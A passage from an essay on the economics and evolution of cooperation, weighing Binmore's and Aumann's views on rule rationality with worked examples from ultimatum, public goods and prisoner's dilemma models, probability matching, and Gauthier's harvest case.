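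They also had 216 people put virtual coins into a "black box" and see how many came out. The players did not know that they were in a public goods game or that other people's choices affected their results. When a player's own choices controlled 43% of the payoff range, average contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When those choices controlled only 11% or 12%, contributions finished at just over half, so on average people learned nothing.

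This experiment supports Binmore's view that people learn to look after their own payoffs, but it casts doubt on his account of how they begin. People who didn't know anyone else was involved put in 46%, close to the 49% that people put in at the start of ordinary public goods games. Many students may give about half because they don't know what to do. In ten other games, giving everything was best for both the giver and the group, yet players began by giving only 66%. Estimates of the share of players who are confused range from about half in early studies to between 4% and 10% in some later ones. Confusion explains the Orma's contributions less well, since they recognised the game and the wealthier players gave more.

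The restart effect, which James Andreoni described in 1988, suggests that people do not reduce their contributions only because they have learned which choice earns the most. If the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game after contributions have declined, they jump back up. People who had just learned that giving loses money would have no obvious reason to try it again, unless they were staying in the same group and hoped to encourage the others. Woodward considers restart effects more convincing evidence of social preferences than results from one-shot games.

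Binmore accepts that experimenters can interrupt the decline in cooperation in various ways, but says that it resumes once they stop intervening. This is accurate, but it does not explain why cooperation jumps after a restart. His theory could explain the jump if a new start triggers the norm again. In that case, though, experience teaches people to set the norm aside for a while rather than erasing it.

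### Why do people keep refusing low offers?

Contributions in public goods games fall over ten or so rounds, but behaviour in the ultimatum game changes much less over the same number of rounds. Binmore attributes this difference to the number of equilibria. Selfish players have only one equilibrium in the one-shot public goods game, whereas the ultimatum game has one for every possible split. People who bring a customary split into the laboratory are therefore already at or near an equilibrium and have little reason to change.

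Suppose the custom is to offer $15 out of $40 and to refuse anything less. A proposer who offers $10 gets nothing instead of $25, and soon learns to offer more. A responder who would accept $10 does better than one who would refuse it, but only when somebody offers $10. If that happens once in a hundred games, refusing costs a responder ten cents a game on average. Proposers therefore learn to follow the custom much faster than responders learn to accept less.

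Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson simulated this process in 1995. In their model, strategies that earn more than average become more common, with small disturbances along the way. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) reproduces one of the simulations, in which proposers began by offering $33 of $40 and eventually offered $10. The modellers chose their settings to produce the final split, so it is not a prediction. Binmore's point is that the population took about 5,000 rounds to move far from where it began. *Economic Man—or Straw Man?* gives 60,000 for what appears to be the same simulation, but either number is far more than anyone could run in a laboratory.

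The simulation shows how a custom of refusing low offers could survive for a very long time, but real players are not quite at such an equilibrium. If they all shared the same custom, proposers would follow it and responders would refuse nothing. In fact, responders refuse about 16% of offers. If the refused offers averaged a fifth of the money, refusing would cost responders about 3% of the total per game on average, which is small but not negligible.

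A more serious problem is that responders have little to learn, as Samuelson himself has noted. Slow trial and error can explain why a population that learns only from its results keeps a custom, but not why a person who understands the choice still wants to refuse the offer.

### Is it a norm or a preference?

Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Joseph Henrich think such a person has a social preference. Gintis calls it strong reciprocity, meaning that people like to return kindness and punish bad behaviour even when they have nothing to gain.

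Fehr and Simon Gächter provided some of the main evidence in 2000. They had people play ten rounds of a public goods game, and contributions fell as usual. They then let players pay a small amount to take a larger amount from someone who had contributed too little. Contributions rose until most people were giving a lot. As Woodward points out, some people in such experiments pay to punish others even in the final round, when it is too late to change anyone's behaviour.

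Binmore replies that a trace of anger would be enough to sustain cooperation in this game. He relies on a model by Jakub Steiner, in which the players punish only the worst free rider. In the four-person game, someone who gives nothing instead of $10 saves $5, so losing slightly more than $5 would deter them. If every dollar spent on punishment takes three from the target, imposing that loss costs about $1.70 in total, or less than 60 cents for each of the other three players. Nobody wants to be the worst free rider, so everybody contributes and the punishers seldom have to pay.

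This argument reduces the size of the social preference needed to explain the experiment's results, but some social preference is still needed. Binmore accepts this. He thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, and suggests that this tendency evolved when humans lived in small groups of relatives, but he objects to the claim that such preferences are large.

He makes a similar reply about an experiment in which Fehr and colleagues had people act as employers and workers. Workers put in more effort when employers paid them generously, although employers could not punish shirking. Binmore found that in the final round, 16 of the 26 workers who had a chance to repay a generous wage made the minimum effort. He suspects that many had worked hard earlier only to keep wages high. In his model, everyone cooperates until near the end even if only one player in eight is committed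 to returning favours, because the selfish players gain by imitating the committed ones. But in the experiment, a substantial minority, ten of the 26, still made more than the minimum effort when they could gain nothing by it.

Henrich and colleagues looked for social preferences outside universities by running ultimatum games with 564 pairs of people in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, and no society behaved as theorists would expect of purely selfish players. Offers were higher in societies that depended more on cooperation outside the family and in those more involved in markets. These two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies, although the researchers based them partly on their own judgement.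 Individual differences in age, sex and wealth explained very little.

People often played in ways that resembled local customs. In Lamalera, a designated person carefully divides each whale among the crew and other members of the community, and most proposers split the money equally. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often offered more than half and responders often refused. In their villages, someone who accepts a large gift takes on a debt, which the giver may call in at an awkward time.

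A simple dislike of inequality cannot easily explain these refusals. Fehr and Schmidt's model also includes a penalty for being ahead of others, but a responder who accepts $24 out of $40 is only $8 ahead. Refusing would be worthwhile only if the penalty were more than $3 for every dollar of that lead. Fehr and Schmidt used 60 cents. Binmore criticises this choice because their data from ultimatum games allowed a wide range of values and they picked one that seemed plausible.

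Henrich and colleagues think people acquire preferences from the society in which they grow up, so preferences can differ between societies, and a norm such as treating strangers fairly becomes a goal in itself. An Au responder, for example, might actually dislike being in debt. This view is close to Binmore's, since both expect people to behave in the laboratory as they have learned to behave at home. The main difference is that people should keep pursuing a goal in itself after they discover that it costs them money, whereas Binmore expects a norm to disappear once it stops being an equilibrium.

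The Aché of Paraguay offer a test of Binmore's explanation over decades instead of rounds of a game. They were full-time foragers until about thirty years before the study, then settled down to grow crops. Binmore predicts that their old custom of sharing will give way to a stronger sense of private property, because farmers who share everything attract free riders. Yet the Aché gave an average of 65% in the public goods game, the highest of any group that played it. They still go on long foraging trips and share the meat, so the old norm may still suit part of their life. If Binmore is right, the norm should weaken as they forage less.

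Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people treat one-shot and repeated games alike. Responders in their experiment faced a new proposer in each of ten rounds. In one version, proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted before, and the great majority of responders then held out for more. They evidently understood when a reputation was worth having. This rules out the idea that people blindly play every game as if it were repeated. Binmore does not hold this view, since he thinks people can adapt, but he still has to explain why responders refuse offers when they know that refusing cannot benefit them.

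Woodward thinks the result is also a problem for the other side. If people behave differently in one-shot and repeated games, economists cannot safely use preferences measured in a one-shot game to explain why people contribute to a real harambee. But if people carry their everyday behaviour into the laboratory, self-interest in the repeated game may be enough to explain that behaviour.

He also raises the example of people who tip in restaurants they will never visit again. They make this choice many times with different waiters, much like players who meet a new partner in every round. The norm has survived years of this experience even though nobody checks whether they tip, whereas Binmore believes that people would soon learn to cheat on their taxes if the authorities stopped checking returns.

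### Do newcomers maximise anything?

Binmore and Aumann agree that people bring rules from everyday life into one-shot games, but Binmore makes a weaker claim about those rules. He requires only that a rule be a Nash equilibrium of the everyday game, meaning that each person does best to follow it as long as the others do. A different rule might have made all of them better off.

He also rejects the idea that newcomers to a game are maximising something, whether money or a broader kind of utility. Don Ross, who took part in the 2006 debate, pointed out that economists can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising some utility function. Binmore answers that such a description is useful only if it predicts what people will do in new situations. He thinks a function fitted to inexperienced players fails this test because it does not predict how the same people will play after some practice,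 or how people in another society will play the same game. He and his colleagues also found that no preference based only on the two players' earnings could explain behaviour in ultimatum games with a second stage of bargaining.

Binmore concludes that when people first face a new problem, it is "not useful to model them as maximizing anything at all". In his view, they do not automatically behave rationally, and if they come to do so, it is largely because they have learned from that problem itself. Aumann, by contrast, thinks people on the whole act rationally because evolution and learning have already equipped them with good rules.

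## Would evolution favour cooperating with strangers?

Aumann expects evolution to have given people good rules, so a tendency to cooperate with strangers should have benefited those who had it, at least in the past. Biologists, psychologists and economists have built models to find out when it would be beneficial. Most of them start from the fact that people who have just met seldom know whether they will meet again.

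### The chance of meeting again

Suppose Ann meets Bob. Cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises his by b, which is larger than c, and he has the same choice. With probability p their interaction can continue, and each round is followed by another with probability d. Otherwise they meet only once. Ann cannot tell which kind of interaction she is in. Bob cooperates until she defects, then always defects.

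If Ann defects at once, she gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets b − c in the first round and in every later one. A relationship that can continue has d/(1 − d) later rounds on average, so she gains by cooperating if

p(b − c) × d/(1 − d) > c

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, there are nine later rounds on average, each worth 2 to Ann. The left side is then 18p, so p only has to exceed 1/18, or about 5.6%. She should cooperate even if she is 94% sure she will never see Bob again.

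Similar arithmetic can justify refusing a low offer. Suppose a responder who refuses $5 out of $40 will get $15 instead of $5 from the same proposer in every later round. Refusing costs $5 now and brings in $90 on average if the relationship can continue, so refusing is again worthwhile if p exceeds 1/18.

The most important assumption is that Bob already cooperates. If only some strangers cooperate, the left side of the inequality must be multiplied by their share. When one stranger in ten cooperates, p must exceed 5/9. When fewer than one in 18 do, Ann loses by cooperating even if every relationship can continue. The inequality therefore explains how cooperation with strangers could last among people who already cooperate, but not how it could begin.

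### Agents who are unsure

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated evolution under this kind of uncertainty. In each generation, their program paired 500 agents at random to play either a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw a single number that stood for all the hints people get about whether they will meet again, such as a familiar accent or being far from home. High numbers were more common in repeated games, but the ranges for the two kinds of game overlapped.

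An agent could defect throughout or play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring, with small mutations. Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

In one set of simulations, the agents formed their beliefs optimally. They combined the number they saw with the true frequency of one-shot games and concluded that the game was whichever kind was more likely. Evolution could change how often they cooperated after reaching each conclusion. At the start, they almost never cooperated if they thought the game was one-shot.

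The table shows what happened when b was 3, c was 1 and half the games were one-shot. The third column applies the inequality above.

| Average length of a repeated game | Chance that a game judged one-shot is repeated | Chance needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation that evolved in games judged one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

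In the last row, the chance of repetition is only just high enough for cooperation to benefit agents. They gained little by cooperating, which probably explains why they evolved only about halfway towards cooperation.

In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed before concluding that a game was repeated. They evolved to need very little. With similarly modest benefits from cooperation, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Their beliefs became less accurate, but their payoffs rose because they lost less by cooperating in a one-shot game than by missing out on a long cooperative relationship.

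Delton and colleagues ran 12,000 simulations, half of them with agents who sometimes defected by accident. Cooperation in one-shot games evolved under most conditions. The main exceptions were conditions with small benefits and short relationships, where agents often didn't cooperate in repeated games either. Accidental defections substantially reduced one-shot cooperation when 90% of games were one-shot.

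This cooperation, which Delton and colleagues call "irrational" (their quotation marks), is act rational given what the agents know. An agent who knows that there is a 16% chance of meeting again, and who weighs the payoffs, will choose to cooperate. The agents in the simulation appear inconsistent only because they turn that 16% chance into a definite belief that they won't meet again.

In the laboratory, by contrast, anyone who fully believes the experimenter's assurances should put the chance of meeting again close to zero, far below 5.6%, and defect. Delton and colleagues suggest that the assessment governing people's behaviour may be separate from the belief they report. If so, cooperation in the laboratory is a misfire of an evolved tendency to cooperate. The simulations show that this tendency could have evolved, but not that it persists despite an experimenter's assurances.

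People don't seem to work out the inequality for themselves. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that behaved exactly like Bob, and told them so. Only 1% to 3% always did what rational choice theory predicts, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Perfect agreement is a demanding standard, but these players didn't face the uncertainty about a partner's strategy that people face in ordinary life.

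### Zefferman's criticism

In a 2014 critique, Matthew Zefferman argued that uncertainty about future meetings does not explain one-shot cooperation, and that cultural selection is also necessary. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, describe his four sets of simulations. Two reproduced the original result. In the other two, which included a different mix of strategies, one-shot cooperation did not evolve.

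Delton and Krasnow reply that their own model predicts this. With Zefferman's mix of strategies, the best opening move is to defect even in a relationship that is certain to be long. An agent then loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting, so it has no reason to cooperate as a precaution.

Forgiving partners could have this effect. Suppose Bob overlooks a first defection. Ann can then save the cost of 1 by defecting in the first round and cooperate in any later rounds. If Bob instead retaliates for one round and then forgives her, defecting first saves her 1 but loses her 3 if there is a second round. With the numbers used earlier, she should cooperate at the start only if p exceeds 37%, instead of 5.6%. The agents in the 2011 simulations could not defect first and cooperate later, because any agent that defected in the first round had to go on defecting.

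The reply shows that Zefferman's results are consistent with the 2011 model, but also that the model relies on a large assumption. Delton and Krasnow say they assumed people cooperate in long relationships and asked only what uncertainty would add. They point out that leading advocates of cultural selection make the same assumption. In their view, Zefferman wants an explanation of cooperation in general, which they had not tried to give.

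### Paying to think

In 2016, Adam Bear and David Rand modelled the evolution of cooperation with a payoff penalty for deliberating. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes the model. Each game is repeated with probability p and otherwise one-shot. An agent can act on intuition, which gives the same response in both kinds of game, or accept the penalty and deliberate, which tells it which kind of game it is in and lets it choose accordingly. The penalty is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and each agent has a maximum it will accept.

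In their simulations, b is 4 and c is 1. The payoff from a repeated game is the average per round, which is 3 for each agent if both cooperate and 0 if either defects. If everyone else cooperates in repeated games, cooperating by default earns 3 more than defecting by default in a repeated game and 1 less in a one-shot game, so it does better when p is above one-quarter. This threshold is much higher than 1/18 because a repeated game counts for no more here than a one-shot game.

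An agent who cooperates by default can avoid losing 1 in a one-shot game by deliberating. One-shot games make up a share 1 − p of all games, so deliberating is worth at most 1 − p, which shrinks as one-shot games become rarer. If 30% of games are repeated, such agents deliberate 70% of the time and so cooperate in 30% of one-shot games. If 90% are repeated, they deliberate only 10% of the time and cooperate in 90% of one-shot games.

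Bear and Rand found that evolution favoured only two types of agent. When repeated games are rare, agents always defect and never deliberate. Once the probability p that a game is repeated passes about 0.3, agents cooperate by default and sometimes deliberate, defecting if they discover that the game is one-shot. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the same two types among agents that learn from their own rewards. This helps Aumann's argument, which relies on learning as well as evolution. Mosleh and Rand found that evolution favours cooperation by default at a lower p when agents interact with only a few neighbours, because cooperators then tend to meet each other.

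Intuition in this model ignores the situation completely, which is too extreme. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, let intuition sometimes recognise the kind of game correctly. Agents could then evolve to follow their first impression, but when repeated games were common enough, they ignored it and cooperated anyway. Suppose first impressions are right three times out of four and 90% of games are repeated. A game that seems one-shot is still 75% likely to be repeated, so cooperating makes sense. Evolution can therefore favour a crude rule even when a finer one takes no extra effort to follow.

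In the original model, deliberation never makes anyone more cooperative, a prediction that experimenters have tested by hurrying people's decisions. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017), Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed that this result depends on how the costs of thinking are distributed. With other distributions, evolution can also produce agents who defect by default and deliberate in order to cooperate. Their seminar summary (*PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, 2016) gives the example of a hump-shaped distribution, such as the normal distribution, in which intermediate costs are the most common.

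Suppose, as a simplified example, that 20% of games are repeated and everybody defects by default. An agent who deliberates can gain 3 in a repeated game, but only if the partner also deliberates and cooperates. If partners deliberate half the time, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. If the cost of deliberating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, deliberating is then worthwhile in only 30% of games. Once everyone deliberates in only 30% of games, the average gain falls to 0.18, and deliberation keeps declining until nobody deliberates.

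Now suppose deliberating lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 in nine games out of ten and by 1 in the rest. If everyone deliberates whenever the loss is 0.2, doing so gains them 0.54 on average, more than the 0.2 they lose, so they have reason to continue. When the loss is 1, they defect, because cooperating without knowing the kind of game would gain 0.54 on average and lose 0.8.

Nobody knows how the time and effort needed to think varied during human evolution, so these models cannot show whether people's first impulse should be generous or selfish. Jagau and van Veelen also found equilibria in which players wait to see whether the relationship continues, without thinking or guessing.

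### Cooperating without looking

An agent may have a reason not to look at information even when it is freely available. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) studied a game in which a sealed envelope contains the payoff the first player would get by defecting. The first player decides whether to open it. The second player sees whether the envelope has been opened, but not what it contains, and decides whether to continue. If the second player continues, the first player cooperates or defects, and the game ends.

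Suppose Ann has the envelope. If Bob continues and she cooperates, each of them gets 1. If she defects, she gets 0 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%, and Bob always loses 10. If Bob leaves, both get nothing.

If Ann looks, she will defect whenever the envelope contains 3. Bob would then average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so he would leave. If she doesn't look, she will cooperate, because cooperating gives her 1 and defecting would give her 0.6 on average. Bob can then safely continue. One time in five, Ann gives up 2 points without knowing it, but she earns more than if Bob had left.

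With these payoffs, Ann cooperates without looking when the temptation is low in at least 67% but fewer than 91% of cases. Below this range, she would do better to defect without looking, so Bob leaves. Above it, she betrays him so seldom that he stays even if she looks. Cooperating without looking is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when temptation is rare but betrayal would do serious damage.

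Hilbe and colleagues offer this as another explanation of generosity in one-shot games. It does not require that the players meet again or that thinking takes time or effort, but Bob has to see whether Ann looks. In an anonymous experiment, nobody sees how a player reaches a decision, so a player gains no trust by not looking. The habit of not looking could still explain behaviour in such experiments if people have acquired it where others can watch them.

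### Is one-shot cooperation a maladaptation?

Biologists call a trait a maladaptation if it reduces its owner's chances of surviving and reproducing. On one view, cooperating in anonymous experiments is a maladaptation because it comes from a psychology that evolved for long relationships. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argued against this view in *Is strong reciprocity a maladaptation?* (2003). They said that ancestral people did meet strangers, so natural selection could have shaped how people treated strangers, and that people today clearly distinguish one-shot games from repeated ones.

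If one ancestral stranger in ten turned up again, p would be 10%, and by the inequality cooperation would still be worthwhile in the earlier example. Fehr and Henrich's argument therefore requires meetings that people could recognise as almost certainly the last. Delton and colleagues think that even a 10% share of one-shot encounters is probably about ten times too high for people living in hunter-gatherer bands. Both sides rely on estimates of a way of life that nobody can now observe.

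The argument about today's behaviour is weaker than it seems. In the experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher described earlier, responders demanded more when they could build a reputation. But the agents in the second set of Delton and colleagues' simulations also distinguished the two kinds of game, cooperating in 99% of repeated games and about 60% of one-shot ones. A psychology that evolved for long relationships should respond to signs that a relationship will be short, but only partially.

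In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) warn about anonymous experiments, citing Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein's 2006 critique of how some researchers had interpreted experimental games. They compare these experiments with contraception. Men are attracted to women who are using birth control, although attraction evolved to find partners who could have children. Nobody concludes from this that attraction did not evolve for reproduction. In the same way, they argue, people may punish strangers in an anonymous game because punishment evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment.

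The comparison shows that a behaviour can continue when it no longer serves its original purpose, even among people who know this. But the comparison, like Aumann's appeal to contrived situations, needs predictions about which details will change people's behaviour. Krasnow and Delton predict that people will punish more readily when they are physically strong or well connected, when the offender is likely to harm them again, and when they might want to cooperate with the offender later.

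The word "maladaptation" also blurs the earlier distinction between an acceptable loss and a habit left over from another environment. An ancestral person who helped a stranger and never saw them again took an acceptable loss, because the bet was worth making. A student who helps an anonymous partner in a laboratory is following the leftover habit in a setting where the bet is a bad one.

### Is repetition enough?

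Two decades later, Fehr and his colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024). They argue that repeated meetings alone cannot explain one-shot cooperation, because such meetings cannot reliably sustain cooperation even among people who meet again.

In their model, two players start each round with the same amount of money, say $1. One can give the other any part of it, and the other can then give something back. The experimenter doubles each gift. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to whatever the partner last gave. Because gifts can vary in size, players can cooperate to different degrees, unlike in the usual prisoner's dilemma.

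At first, evolution often favours generous openings and what Efferson and colleagues call escalating reciprocity, in which people give back more than they received. Once everybody gives the full dollar, nobody can give more, so strong and weak escalators behave alike. Natural selection then has little effect on how strongly people escalate, and the strategies drift at random.

An example suggests why this is dangerous. Suppose Ann would give 60 cents if Bob gave nothing and a dollar if he gave a dollar, with her gift rising linearly in between. If Bob keeps back 10 cents, her gift falls by 4 cents, which costs him 8 cents after doubling, so he gains 2. If Ann would give only 40 cents when Bob gave nothing, keeping back 10 cents would cost him 12, so he would lose 2. Both versions of Ann behave identically as long as everybody gives a dollar, but Bob can exploit only the more generous one.

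Efferson and colleagues found that a strategy they call ambiguous reciprocity can invade at this point. Someone using it gives back more than they received when the partner is mean, and less when the partner is generous. Ambiguous strategies do not last either, because people who always give back a little less replace them, and cooperation collapses. It collapsed whether pairs met 100 or 1,000 times, and quadrupling the gifts instead of doubling them made little difference. Repetition sustained cooperation only when the modellers ruled out ambiguous strategies in advance.

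They then tried competition between groups, in which groups with more resources tend to defeat groups with fewer. On its own, this supported cooperation only if few people moved between groups, small differences in resources usually decided who won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. Repetition and group competition together supported much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, under a wide range of conditions. People evolved to open generously with members of their own group and give back more than they received, but to open meanly with outsiders and give back less.

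Repeated meetings already create a cooperative equilibrium, in which people have their own reason to cooperate, but random drift keeps undermining it. Competition between groups makes it more stable by favouring the groups that remain cooperative. This differs somewhat from the familiar story in which individuals sacrifice themselves so that their group can win. The groups don't have to be very different, since only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies in the simulations was between groups.

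Efferson and colleagues compared these predictions with how Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea played a one-shot version of the game. The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the player's own group. Second movers gave back more than they received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was from the other group. This matches what evolved when the modellers combined repetition with group competition. With repetition alone, the model predicts that people will give back less than they received even within their own group.

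The second movers' behaviour is the stronger evidence, because many theories predict kindness towards one's own group. But the result comes from two neighbouring groups, and Binmore could explain it by local customs about how to treat insiders and outsiders. Efferson and colleagues leave the question of how widespread the pattern is to later research.

Their argument is also compatible with much of the 2011 explanation. Delton and colleagues assumed that people cooperate in long relationships, and Efferson and colleagues dispute that repetition alone could have produced such people. If group competition helped to produce them, uncertainty about future meetings could still lead them to be generous to a stranger from their own group, but they would have much less reason to be generous to an outsider. In many laboratory experiments, players learn nothing about an anonymous partner's group, so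 the prediction depends on whether a student treats a fellow student as a member of their own group.

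## Does a rule's good origin make it rational to follow it now?

If evolution gave people a tendency to cooperate with strangers and refuse low offers, that would explain why they do so in a laboratory, but it would not give them a reason to. Aumann judges a rule ex ante, before anyone knows which situation will arise. The absent-minded driver can do this by comparing plans before setting out. Responders in the ultimatum game usually haven't compared rules in advance. Their rule for handling insulting offers came from natural selection, their own experience and the people who brought them up.

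These processes can partly replace a planner because, like the training of an AI system, they tend to preserve rules that did well in the past. But natural selection preserves whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run, and the person who inherits a rule may want something else. Even a rule that benefits them over a lifetime may harm them today.

### Betting on the weather

Probability matching, one of Aumann's examples, shows how natural selection can favour behaviour that is not in the individual's interest. Suppose people guess the results of a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and earn a dollar for each correct guess. Guessing heads every time earns $75 on average. But many people guess heads only about 75% of the time, so they are right in about 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and earn about $62.50 on average, $12.50 less than if they always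 guessed heads.

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, showed how natural selection could produce this habit. The animals in their model live for one season, make one choice and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's probability of making each choice. Suppose the season is sunny with probability 0.75. An animal that bets on sun has three offspring if the season is sunny and none if it rains. The results are reversed for an animal that bets on rain.

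Betting on sun gives an animal an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, and no other choice gives it more. But if every member of a lineage bets on sun, the first rainy season wipes the lineage out. The table compares this lineage with others whose members each bet on sun with a lower probability. The last column gives the number of descendants per founder after three sunny seasons and one rainy one.

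| Probability of betting on sun | Growth in a sunny season | Growth in a rainy season | Expected offspring | Descendants after four seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3 | × 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 90% | × 2.7 | × 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 75% | × 2.25 | × 0.75 | 1.875 | 8.5 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Growth multiplies from one season to the next, so one very bad season can undo many good ones. If f is the probability of betting on sun, long-run growth per generation is

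(3f)^0.75 × (3(1 − f))^0.25

This is highest when f is 0.75, the same as the probability of sun, and the lineage then grows by a factor of about 1.71 per generation.

The result counts against the view that natural selection finds the rule with the highest average payoff. After ten seasons, the lineage that always bets on sun has an average of 3,325 descendants per founder, compared with 537 for the lineage that matches. But that higher average comes entirely from a 5.6% chance of ten sunny seasons in a row, which would leave 59,049 descendants; otherwise, the lineage dies out. If V(r) measures offspring, "always bet on sun" is the better rule, yet the surviving animals will almost certainly be the ones that match.

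The disagreement arises only because the whole lineage faces the same weather. If each animal had its own weather, about three-quarters of those betting on sun would succeed every season. Their lineage would grow by a factor of 2.25 each season and soon outnumber a lineage that matched, which would grow by 1.875. According to an MIT Sloan article about Lo's later work, when risks are independent, "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us". A milder penalty can also remove the disagreement. If a wrong bet still left one offspring instead of none, always betting on sun would be best for the lineage too.

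These conditions make the model a doubtful explanation of what people do with coins. Brennan and Lo point out that ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates also match probabilities, which suggests to them that the habit is very old. But an animal that makes hundreds of separate bets in its lifetime, each with a small effect on its offspring, loses little from one wrong guess. Natural selection would then favour betting on sun every time. The model shows that a habit can evolve even though it lowers the average payoff of each animal that has it, but not that human probability matching began this way.

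### Does the individual lose anything?

William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described "adaptive coin-flipping" of this kind in 1982. According to Brennan and Lo, Cooper and Kaplan considered it a form of altruism, because an animal that bets on rain seems to give up some of its own prospects for the good of the population.

In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), Grafen replied that biologists should count an animal's offspring relative to the population average. In a population that matches, the average animal has 2.25 offspring in a sunny season and 0.75 in a rainy one. An animal that bets on sun has 4/3 of the average in sunny seasons, which occur three-quarters of the time, so its relative number of offspring averages 1. An animal that bets on rain has four times the average in rainy seasons, which occur a quarter of the time, so its relative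 number also averages 1, and neither animal is making a sacrifice.

Grafen's measure restores the agreement between natural selection and the individual, but only if the individual wants a larger share of the next generation. Someone who earns a dollar for each correct guess of a coin toss wants dollars, and doesn't care that their few correct guesses of tails came when most other people were wrong.

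According to Skuse, Aumann said at Lindau in 2022 that rules of thumb are "almost always beneficial because they evolved". This reasoning depends on the assumption that whatever benefits the lineage also benefits the person using the rule. That is reasonable for hunger, since people want to stay alive, but it needs to be checked for other rules.

### Learning and culture

Learning within a person's own life serves that person more directly. A trader who gets better bids after refusing insulting ones, and so keeps refusing them, has learned the habit from their own profits. Some probability matching can even make sense as a way to learn. In an example Aumann credits to Drèze, a driver choosing a route to work occasionally takes the road that is usually slower, and so finds out whether it has improved. But guessing tails doesn't teach people more about a coin, because they see how it lands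 whatever they guess.

However, people can learn only from situations they have experienced. In the earlier example, one insulting offer in a thousand came in an anonymous one-shot game, so someone who has received 200 insulting offers has an 82% chance of never having played one of those games. That person may have learned that refusing works well at the market, but has had no chance to learn whether it works in the laboratory.

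People can draw on their culture for experience they lack. If they copy whoever is doing well, useful rules will tend to spread, as Heller and Winter assume. But a habit that benefits only the people who teach it can also spread quickly. Suppose shopkeepers teach their customers that haggling is rude, and each year every ten people who believe this convince one more. After 20 years, nearly seven times as many people will believe it, even if they all pay higher prices as a result.

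*Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) argues that evolutionary explanations in psychology and economics have a limited scope. It concludes that rule rationality is a call for behavioural economists to find evolutionary explanations where they can, rather than the new paradigm Aumann had proposed. This seems right about where rules come from, but to show that a rule serves the person who follows it, an economist also has to identify the process that produced it and compare what that process rewards with what the person wants.

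### Gauthier's harvest

Even if a rule passes this test and serves its user over a lifetime, philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to follow the rule on an occasion when breaking it would be better.

David Gauthier, whose theory of morality Binmore criticised for relying on readable dispositions, thought a rule's good origin could make it rational to follow now. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first if they expect the farmer to help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, will never see anyone from the area again, and doesn't care about the neighbour.

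Suppose receiving help is worth 5 and giving it costs 2. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer gets 5 by leaving and 3 by helping in return. A farmer who always chooses the best act will leave. The neighbour, a good judge of sincerity, foresees this and doesn't help, so the farmer gets 0. A farmer who can sincerely promise to return the help gets 3.

Gauthier argues that the farmer can't sincerely assure the neighbour of help while expecting to have better reason to break the assurance than to keep it. The farmer could give the assurance and later break it, but couldn't choose at the outset to do both. The best overall course of action the farmer can choose therefore includes helping the neighbour, and Gauthier thinks this is sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

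Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion by thinking about plans. In what he called resolute choice, a person adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even if they would later prefer to do something else. People who can do this can also choose plans that they would be tempted to abandon. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, identifies the principle that Gauthier and McClennen share. In orthodox decision theory, an act is rational if it has the best outcome for the person. Gauthier and McClennen instead consider an act rational if a rational rule requires it, and they judge whether the rule is rational by its outcomes. Eggleston calls this "rule egoism", by analogy with rule utilitarianism.

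### Parfit's coconut

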